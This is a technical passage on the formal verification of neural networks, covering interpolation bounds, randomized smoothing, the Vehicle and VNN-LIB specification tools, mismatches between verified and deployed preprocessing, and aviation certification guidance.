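The bilinear weights depend on where the sampled point falls between four source pixels, and those four pixels change as the point moves. Rotating a 224 by 224 picture by 1 degree moves its corners by 2.75 pixels, which is too far for one simple approximation. The verifier can divide the range of angles into small intervals and verify each one separately. Limiting corner movement to a tenth of a pixel per interval takes 28 intervals for 1 degree, or 551 for the range from −10 to 10 degrees. Together these proofs cover every angle in the range, including those that would be missed by testing 551 individual angles.

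A 1% zoom about the centre moves the corners by 1.6 pixels and needs the same treatment. If an attacker can also edit pixels, the calculation multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain pixel values. These products are nonlinear, so the verifier has to approximate them as well.

Many tools cannot look up pixels at a varying position, so researchers often compute the possible pixel values first. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark does this for a camera that moves or turns in a room. Its designers projected a detailed three-dimensional model of the room into images and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier receives 5,376 independent ranges, even though only one number, the camera's movement, varies. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

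A benchmark on handwritten digits keeps the distortion inside the network. It connects a classifier to a second network trained to produce slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier varies a compact description of the slant. This preserves the relationships between pixels, but the proof covers only the images the second network can produce, which may not include a real slanted digit. An explicit interpolation formula avoids this gap if it matches the distortion the team cares about.

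### Smoothing the whole pipeline

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds for individual steps. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it can be all of h, with the noise added to the decoded pixels. P can include any resize kernel, rounding, clipping or even JPEG compression. The certified l2 radius then applies to the decoded pixels.

If the software draws its samples by running the production code, the certificate covers P′ and the team does not need to compare P′ with P. That code has to accept noisy images, whose values are fractional and may fall outside the valid range. The software can round and clip them first, because those steps become part of h. The method still cannot be applied to the JPEG file itself, since adding Gaussian noise to compressed bytes would usually make the file unreadable.

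The main drawback is repeating the preprocessing for every noisy copy of an image. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. If resizing a large image takes 5 milliseconds, resizing every copy adds more than eight minutes. The averaging shortcut for disjoint blocks can avoid this, but only when the software does not round or clip the noisy image before or after resizing.

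Returning a label takes fewer samples than certifying one. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure returned no label for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. This share fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise it with an edit just inside the certified radius, which narrows the margin of the vote without changing the winner.

The noise also lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifiers correctly classified 67% of unmodified images with σ = 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. The network has to train on noisy images to do even this well. If the noise is added before resizing, the training images should go through the same steps in the same order.

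Smoothing is especially useful when someone else owns part of the pipeline. Clients of Qu and colleagues' cloud service cannot use bound propagation on the whole system without the encoder's weights, but they can smooth it by sending noisy pictures to the service. That might take 10,000 queries for each test picture, compared with two if the company converts the client's radius.

The smoothing proof assumes that two successive changes are equivalent to a single combined change. This holds for noise added to pixels, but interpolation breaks it when the noise is added to a rotation angle or a shift distance. For example, shifting the row 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 by half a pixel gives two values of 50. Another half-pixel shift gives 25, 50 and 25, whereas a single whole-pixel shift preserves the value of 100. A certificate for angles or distances therefore has to include a bound on the interpolation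 error.

These certificates apply only if production takes the vote with the same σ and adds the noise at the same point. Moving the noise from before the resize to after it generally changes the classifier, so the team would have to certify it again.

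## Stating the property on raw inputs

A verifier can correctly prove the wrong property. In the normalized query for property 3 of ACAS Xu, for example, the distance lies between −0.3035 and −0.2986, and an aviation expert cannot tell whether those numbers are right. If someone converted the distances from feet incorrectly, the verifier may still return a valid proof for distances other than the intended ones.

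The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's query language, made such mistakes easy. A query listed conditions on inputs called X0, X1 and so on, and on outputs called Y0, Y1 and so on. The verifier checked whether any input met all the conditions, so the author had to write the opposite of the desired property. For example, to prove that Y0 always exceeds Y1, the author writes Y0 ≤ Y1, and the proof succeeds if no input meets the conditions. An author who forgets to reverse the inequality checks a different property. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness query for one small image runs to a couple of thousand lines, although the property takes one line of mathematics. Version 1 also had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it.

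### The embedding gap

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the quantities an expert would use, such as distances in metres, from the embedding space, which contains the vectors that enter the network. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical way to prove that a property of the vectors implies a property in the problem space, and then to use that result in a larger proof.

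They describe the deployed component as u∘f∘e, which means applying e, then f, then u. The embedding function e converts a problem-space input into a vector, so it is the preprocessing map under another name. The network is f, and u converts its output into a usable result. The rest of the program is s. A complete argument needs a property of the network, Ξ (Xi), a property of the component in the problem space, Φ (Phi), and a property of the whole system, Ψ (Psi). It also needs three proofs:

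| Claim | Who or what proves it |
|---|---|
| Ξ(f) | A neural network verifier |
| For every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e) | Vehicle's compiler |
| For every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)) | A person using a proof assistant |

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a human-written proof. It works well for reasoning about physical systems but handles large networks poorly. As of 2024, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

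Neither kind of tool is well suited to the link from Ξ to Φ. Verifiers cannot handle arbitrary code in e and u, and writing out Ξ by hand in a proof assistant is impractical because it may involve hundreds of thousands of inputs. In Vehicle, the user writes Φ, e and u, and the compiler derives Ξ. Because the last two claims hold for every g and h, a team that retrains the network only has to prove Ξ(f) again.

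### A car in a crosswind

The main example in *Vehicle* is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. The system property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road, meaning that its position across the road stays between −3 and 3. At each time step, the wind speed shifts by at most 1 and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change c(x, y) in sideways velocity.

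The component property Φ is that, whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25,

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

These numbers follow from the car's equations of motion. If p₀ and p₁ are the last two positions and w is the latest shift in wind speed, the next position is

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c(x, y) + w.

If the sensor were perfect and c(x, y) equaled −2x + y, every term on the right would cancel except w. Sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, the network's deviation from −2x + y adds less than 1.25, and the wind adds at most 1. The total is below 3, so the car stays on the road, and induction extends the argument to every later step. The readings never exceed 3 + 0.25 = 3.25, so Φ only has to hold for readings up to that value.

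The specification also declares e, which normalizes each reading from metres to (x + 4)/8, mapping the range from −4 to 4 onto 0 to 1. The function u leaves the output unchanged. If X0 and X1 are the normalized values of x and y, the compiler substitutes x = 8X0 − 4 and y = 8X1 − 4, so 2x − y becomes 16X0 − 8X1 − 4.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, show the two resulting queries for the verifier Marabou. Both restrict X0 and X1 to values between 0.09375 and 0.90625. One asks whether

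Y0 + 16X0 − 8X1 ≤ 2.75

is possible, and the other asks the same about

Y0 + 16X0 − 8X1 ≥ 5.25.

If Marabou finds no solution to either query, Φ holds. If it finds a solution, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres. Few people could tell that these queries describe a road, but readers can check the original specification against the car.

Once the proof succeeds, Vehicle exports Φ, still stated in metres, to the proof assistant Agda. The induction about the road then uses Φ as a lemma, so Agda needs no representation of the network.

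### What Vehicle checks and what it trusts

Vehicle's type checker catches arrays of the wrong size and out-of-range indexes. The compiler rejects specifications it cannot translate, including any with a nonlinear e, and reports the reason. It can handle normalization and, in principle, a resize without rounding, but not JPEG decoding. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file. When Agda rechecks the larger proof, Vehicle recomputes the hash and reports a failure if the file has changed.

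*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) adds exports to three more proof assistants: Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Only the Agda and Rocq versions use the stored verification result, so the other two do not detect when the network has been retrained. All four accept the network property as an axiom or assumption without checking the verifier's reasoning, so anyone who relies on the final theorem also has to trust Marabou and the Vehicle compiler.

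Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mistranslation low because Vehicle's language is deliberately small, but their appendix shows what one could look like. The car's normalization is printed as (x + 4)/8 in Agda but as x + 4/8 in Rocq. Rocq divides first, so a reading of 2 metres would become 2.5 instead of 0.75. This may be only a misprint, but if the compiler produced it, Rocq would accept an axiom that Marabou had never checked.

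Vehicle also assumes exact arithmetic. The team has proved in Agda that Vehicle's translation into queries is sound for rational numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results.

Most importantly, Vehicle trusts that the declared e is the code that runs in production. The hash covers the network and any datasets, but not the program that reads the sensor. Suppose a network computes exactly −2x + y under the declared normalization, and production uses (x + 5)/10 instead of (x + 4)/8. The network then responds as if every reading were 0.8 times its true value, and the expression in Φ becomes

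|0.4x − 0.2y|.

At x = 3.25 and y = −3.25 this is 1.95, above the limit of 1.25, so Φ is false for the deployed car. The Marabou proof is still correct, the hash still matches, and Agda still accepts the theorem. The car might still stay on the road, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The inclusion condition does not reveal this fault, because production maps readings between −3.25 and 3.25 to values between 0.175 and 0.825, all inside the range that Marabou checked. Inclusion is enough for an image classifier because the required label is the same for every input in the set. But the car's required output depends on the reading itself, so e must also map each reading to its correct value.

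The guarantee also depends on production using the units that the specification assumes. The 2026 paper applies Vehicle to a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The specification covers patients aged 18 to 89 with a weight from 50 to 100, presumably in kilograms. A doctor can easily see that the guarantee excludes children and anyone who weighs 110 kilograms. But Vehicle's types record the size of an array, not its units. If production supplied pounds, a 40-kilogram patient would appear as 88 and seem to be covered.

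### CAISAR and VNN-LIB 2.0

Vehicle rewrites the bounds and leaves the network file unchanged, which keeps the verification problem small but requires e to be linear. CAISAR, the platform from the ACAS Xu tests, instead builds the conversion into the network file. This makes the verification problem larger, but a team can deploy the same file it verified.

Cordeiro and colleagues compare the two languages. CAISAR can send one specification to many verifiers and let them work together, whereas Vehicle connects to far fewer tools. CAISAR's types do not record array sizes, so some mistakes appear only when the program runs. It also cannot export a result to a proof assistant, so the step from Φ to Ψ must be done outside CAISAR. The comparison credits only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap, which understates what CAISAR can do now that it can convert units.

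*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a formal grammar and semantics, explicit number types and a standard way to run verifiers. VNN-LIB now also has a database of what each verifier supports, built by querying the verifiers. But queries still describe tensor elements, so someone has to convert metres or feet to tensor values before writing one.

The new type checks catch a wrong array shape or number type, but they can miss swapped inputs because the standard matches declared inputs to those in the network file by order, not name. If a network takes same-sized images from a left and a right camera, a query that declares them in reverse order passes the checks and applies each bound to the wrong camera's image.

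Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query. A team could keep the resize step and the classifier in separate files and require the resize step's output to equal the classifier's input. The verifier would then analyse the files used in production rather than a merged copy.

The meaning of a query still depends on the network file, and ONNX lacks a formal semantics. A working group began defining one for a safety-related subset of ONNX in 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that it had announced no release date by 2026. They therefore defined VNN-LIB 2.0 around a "network theory", a list of what any file format must specify, and each version of ONNX can fill in that list later. The standard also lets users declare values as "real", which explicitly permits the verifier to ignore floating-point rounding. Users who do this accept that the result may not hold for the running network.

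### Verification as a programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that many of these faults are failures of programming languages. Developers often write the same property separately for training, for the verifier and for the system proof, and no tool checks that the versions agree. The languages also make it hard to state what a number represents. For example, a yes/no input may be encoded as 0 or 1. Restricting the input to exactly those values forces the verifier to consider separate cases, and ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. People writing the property therefore usually allow any value from 0 to 1. A proof over that range is still valid, but the verifier may instead return a counterexample with the value 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

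Their ideal is a single language for the whole machine-learning pipeline and its properties, with types that can express facts such as permitted ranges, but they raise serious objections to it. They concede that, for the embedding gap, such a language "merely moves the work" into the functions that convert between types. They also note that existing training and verification tools are much further developed, and that checking such detailed types efficiently is difficult. They therefore recommend keeping the tools separate for now and giving them formally specified interfaces.

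The 2026 paper on Vehicle adds a practical objection to working inside one proof assistant. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks in proof assistants supported three operators, while PyTorch has about 3,500.

A better specification language also doesn't ensure that a precise statement is the right one. There is no obvious way to formalize "the classifier recognizes this photograph," as there is for "the car stays on the road." Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to computer vision and natural language processing because those fields lack clear definitions of correctness.

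### Choosing the set of images

For an image classifier, the property is that the label stays the same. Choosing S, the set of raw inputs for which this must hold, is harder. For example, S could be the set of pictures that differ by up to 4 grey levels from a solid grey picture of 8 by 8 pixels, each with the value 136.

The simplest choice is all 8-bit images within that bound:

S = {x : every xᵢ is a whole number from 132 to 140}.

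Each pixel has nine possible values, so S contains 9⁶⁴ images, or about 10⁶¹. The definition is complete and readable, and a verifier can cover all of S with one box. But the definition does not mention files, which are what the service receives.

A second option is every file that decodes to an image in S. If D is the decoder, this set is

{b : D(b) is in S}.

Whether a file belongs to the set now depends on D. For the flat JPEG block described earlier, one acceptable decoder gives 140, which puts the file in the set, and another gives 141, which leaves it out. The definition is therefore incomplete until it names the decoder, its version and its settings.

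If D is the production decoder, every file in the set meets the decoding part of the inclusion condition by definition. But the only general way to tell whether a file belongs to the set is to decode it. A guarantee about a whole class of files still needs a separate bound on the decoded pixels, like the earlier one for re-saved JPEGs.

Users would probably prefer a guarantee for every picture that a person would call the same. The pixel bound leaves out some of these pictures. A solid grey of 141 looks the same as 136 but lies outside S. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, yet it can change a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white. A bound of 4 levels can also include pictures that differ in meaning. If a digit is 8 levels darker than its background, lightening the digit by 4 and darkening the background by 4 erases it.

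This set has no agreed formal definition. People disagree, as the judges of reworded sentences did, and the answer depends on the task, since a radiologist may see a difference between two scans that look identical to anyone else. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the data manifold, the collection of inputs a network will receive in use, usually has no precise definition either, so researchers substitute small regions around the training examples.

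A team can get closer to human judgement by listing specific changes, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees or shifts of up to two pixels. Each change has a formal definition, and people can judge whether examples near the limits still show the same picture. A proof can then cover every change on the list, but only evidence from people can show whether the list is a good match for what they would call the same picture.

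## Checking that the deployed pipeline is the verified one

A precise specification protects the deployed system only if production converts files into tensors the way the proof assumes. The table lists five ways to check this, from weakest to strongest. Here d is the distance between the tensors that the two versions of preprocessing produce. The shrinkage rule subtracts d from the certified radius.

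| Check | What the team learns about d |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy on a test set | Nothing |
| Stored reference tensors | Its exact value for the stored files |
| Random inputs to both versions | A value that most similar inputs stay below |
| A proved bound | A maximum over every permitted input |
| One shared program or graph | It is zero, if settings and hardware also match |

### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

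A simple classifier might compare the average brightness of a picture's two halves and answer "left" or "right". If production adds 10 grey levels to every pixel and no pixel then exceeds 255, both halves brighten equally and every label stays the same, so the two pipelines have the same accuracy. But every tensor is now 10 levels from the centre of its certified ball. If the l∞ radius is 8 levels, the inclusion condition fails on every picture.

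This classifier happens to ignore overall brightness, so the fault is harmless. Another network could give the same labels on the test pictures but change its label when someone slightly edits a brightened picture. An accuracy test would not reveal this, because it uses only unedited pictures.

Accuracy can also hide errors that largely cancel out, as in the five-phone comparison by Cidon and colleagues. Counting the pictures that the two pipelines label differently would reveal these errors, but it still would not measure d.

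### Preprocessing faults in phone apps

In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) describe a tool for finding faults in models that run on phones and similar devices. Engineers who ship such products told them that app developers have to rewrite the training code's preprocessing and have no easy way to check the result. The tool records what the app computes, including the output of each preprocessing function, and runs the same data through a trusted reference pipeline. It first compares the accuracy of the two pipelines. If the app's is lower, the tool compares them layer by layer and then runs short tests for specific causes. One test swaps the red and blue channels and checks whether the outputs then match.

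To measure the damage, the researchers put one fault at a time into image-classification apps on Android phones.

| Fault | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resize function, such as bilinear instead of area | 1–3% |
| Wrong channel order, such as BGR instead of RGB | 7–19% |
| Wrong range, such as 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | Up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

The researchers introduced these faults themselves, so the figures do not indicate how many real apps contain them. The layer comparison also revealed two previously unknown faults in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. These faults had reduced the accuracy of some compressed MobileNet classifiers to zero.

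Checking preprocessing took four lines of code with the tool and 25 without it. For a certificate, a team should compare the tensors even when accuracy has not dropped. In object detection, a different resize function changed the score by only 0.1%, which a team could easily overlook.

The tool's standard error measure divides the root-mean-square difference by the range of the values, so even a 1% error can correspond to an l2 distance far larger than a radius of 0.5.

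### Stored tensors and random inputs

A direct check is to save a set of files with the tensors that P produces from them and require P′ to reproduce those tensors. Comparing the two outputs gives the exact value of d for each saved file.

That is enough for a certificate about one of the saved photographs, even if an attacker edits it. Let d₀ be the distance between the two tensors for the unedited photograph, and let G′ be the gain of P′. An edit of size e moves the production tensor by at most G′e, so it stays within d₀ + G′e of the certified centre. The certificate therefore covers edits of size up to

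(r − d₀)/G′.

Suppose the certified radius is 8 grey levels on the resized picture and the tensors differ by at most 3. If production uses OpenCV's bicubic function, which has an l∞ gain of up to 1.89, the certificate covers changes of up to 2 whole grey levels to the original photograph, compared with 5 for area resizing.

The saved files should include images for which pipelines tend to produce different outputs, such as those with sharp coloured edges, fine stripes, rotation tags, transparency or embedded colour profiles. For text, useful cases include quotation marks, long numbers, accents and runs of spaces. The verified and deployed pipelines should produce identical token sequences.

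Stored tensors provide no bound for files outside the collection. Randomized differential testing is meant to fill this gap by sending many generated inputs through both versions and recording the largest difference. It is a good way to find bugs because a swapped channel or a missing division shows up almost immediately.

If the measured distance is below some threshold for all 3,000 randomly chosen photographs, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of photographs from the same source exceed that threshold. But an attacker can deliberately look for one that does.

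### The largest gap between two resizers

For two resize functions, a team can calculate the worst case instead of searching for it. At a fixed image size, each function multiplies the picture by a matrix, W or W′, so their outputs differ by (W − W′)x. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the largest possible gap in output pixel i is

(255/2) · Σⱼ |W[i,j] − W′[i,j]|.

The factor of one half appears because each row's weights add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have equal totals. A picture reaches the maximum if every source pixel with a positive difference is white and every other is black.

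The earlier row of eight pixels shows how this works. For the first output pixel, the weights of the two bilinear functions, in twenty-eighths, are:

| Source pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antialiased | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | −5 | 7 | 7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute differences add up to 28/28 = 1, so the largest gap is 127.5 levels. The row 0, 255, 255, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 produces this gap because fixed-width resizing returns 255 and antialiased resizing returns 127.5.

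Random testing would probably miss this. On rows of uniformly random pixel values, the gap is typically 33 levels and exceeds 120 only about once in four million rows. In two dimensions, 64 source pixels must take the right values at once, so a random search has practically no chance of getting near the maximum.

The next table compares antialiased bilinear resizing with three other methods at a scaling ratio of 4. The second column gives the larger of the two gaps for the original example row. All figures are in grey levels.

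| Compared with antialiased bilinear | Example row | Worst eight-pixel row | Worst two-dimensional picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 8 | 36 | 112 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 54 | 128 | 206 |
| Nearest-neighbour, Pillow's rule | 127 | 191 | 243 |

Area resizing looked almost interchangeable with antialiased bilinear resizing on the example row, but the two differ by 112 levels on some pictures. Fixed-width and antialiased bilinear resizing can also differ widely across nearly all of a single picture. If the middle four pixels of every 4 by 4 block are white and the rest are black, fixed-width bilinear resizing returns solid white, while antialiased resizing returns a dark grey of 64 away from the borders.

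A worst case this large exceeds the radius of any realistic certificate, so a bound over all pictures is useful mainly when the two functions use the same kernel. Suppose the production code rounds each of the four weights in a fixed-width bilinear resize to the nearest 1/2,048. Each weight is then off by at most 1/4,096, and the outputs differ by at most a quarter of a grey level. If both programs round to whole levels, the final difference is at most one level, and an l∞ radius of 8/255 shrinks to 7/255 for every picture.

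Later steps can enlarge the gap. For example, ImageNet normalization turns a difference of one grey level into a difference of up to 0.0175 in the tensor. If the normalization formulas also differ, the team adds the largest difference between them to the gap. That difference occurs at black or white because both formulas are linear.

The calculation requires the resize function's weights, which a team can recover even if it cannot read the function's code. For an 896 by 896 picture, the team resizes 896 black pictures, each with a different row in white, and 896 more, each with a different column in white. The outputs give the vertical and horizontal weights, to within about 0.002 if the function returns 8-bit values. If some weights are negative, the team uses a grey background instead of black, because clipping would hide results below zero. The method assumes that the function applies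 the same weights to every picture, which no finite number of tests can prove.

### One program for verification and production

The strongest check is to use a single preprocessing implementation for verification and production. If both call the same compiled program, or if preprocessing and the network are in the same graph, the preprocessing mismatch d is zero by construction. Sharing only the source code is weaker because the installed libraries may differ. The team should therefore pin the library versions and settings, record a hash of the complete package and store a few tensors for testing each new machine. A shared program still doesn't detect whether an earlier step supplied the wrong colour format or units.

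Even when preprocessing is identical, the deployed network's arithmetic can differ from the verified network's. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its precision and order. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Szász and colleagues sabotaged a digit classifier by building such sums into it as hidden switches. One version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, on a graphics card, scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one, because the batch size changed the order of addition. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the precision switch and the hardest of three order switches, although that order switch did not activate in any of their eight test environments. They expect that a sound method would have to account for the deployment's precision,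 rounding rules and order of operations, which is much easier if these never vary.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In it, EASA asks companies seeking approval to specify preprocessing for both development and operation, document each step, and show that every operation on the data is reproducible.

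Several objectives concern the move from the trained model to the "inference model", the version that runs on the aircraft or in the control centre:

- The company must set tolerances for comparing the two models' outputs.
- It must identify every conversion and optimization and assess its effect on the model.
- It must verify that these changes have not harmed a defined list of model properties. EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones.
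- It must assess differences between the training and verification platforms, including mathematical libraries, unless it verifies all the properties on the target platform.
- It must measure the inference model's performance on the test set.

These requirements cover much more than equal accuracy. If the company lists robustness around certain inputs as a model property, it has to show that this robustness still holds after the conversion. But the tolerances apply to the models' outputs, and matching outputs do not imply matching tensors. The left-or-right classifier outputs the difference between two averages, which the brightness fault leaves unchanged, so the fault would pass any tolerance on that output.

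SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft of a planned industry standard, defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers would have to assure the models and their preprocessing as a single unit.

The first edition would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, and only functions at or below the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. It would exclude information security, so it would not address attackers who design images to exploit a resize function.

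The draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and missed its target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026, with a separate report on information security due the same day.

EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.
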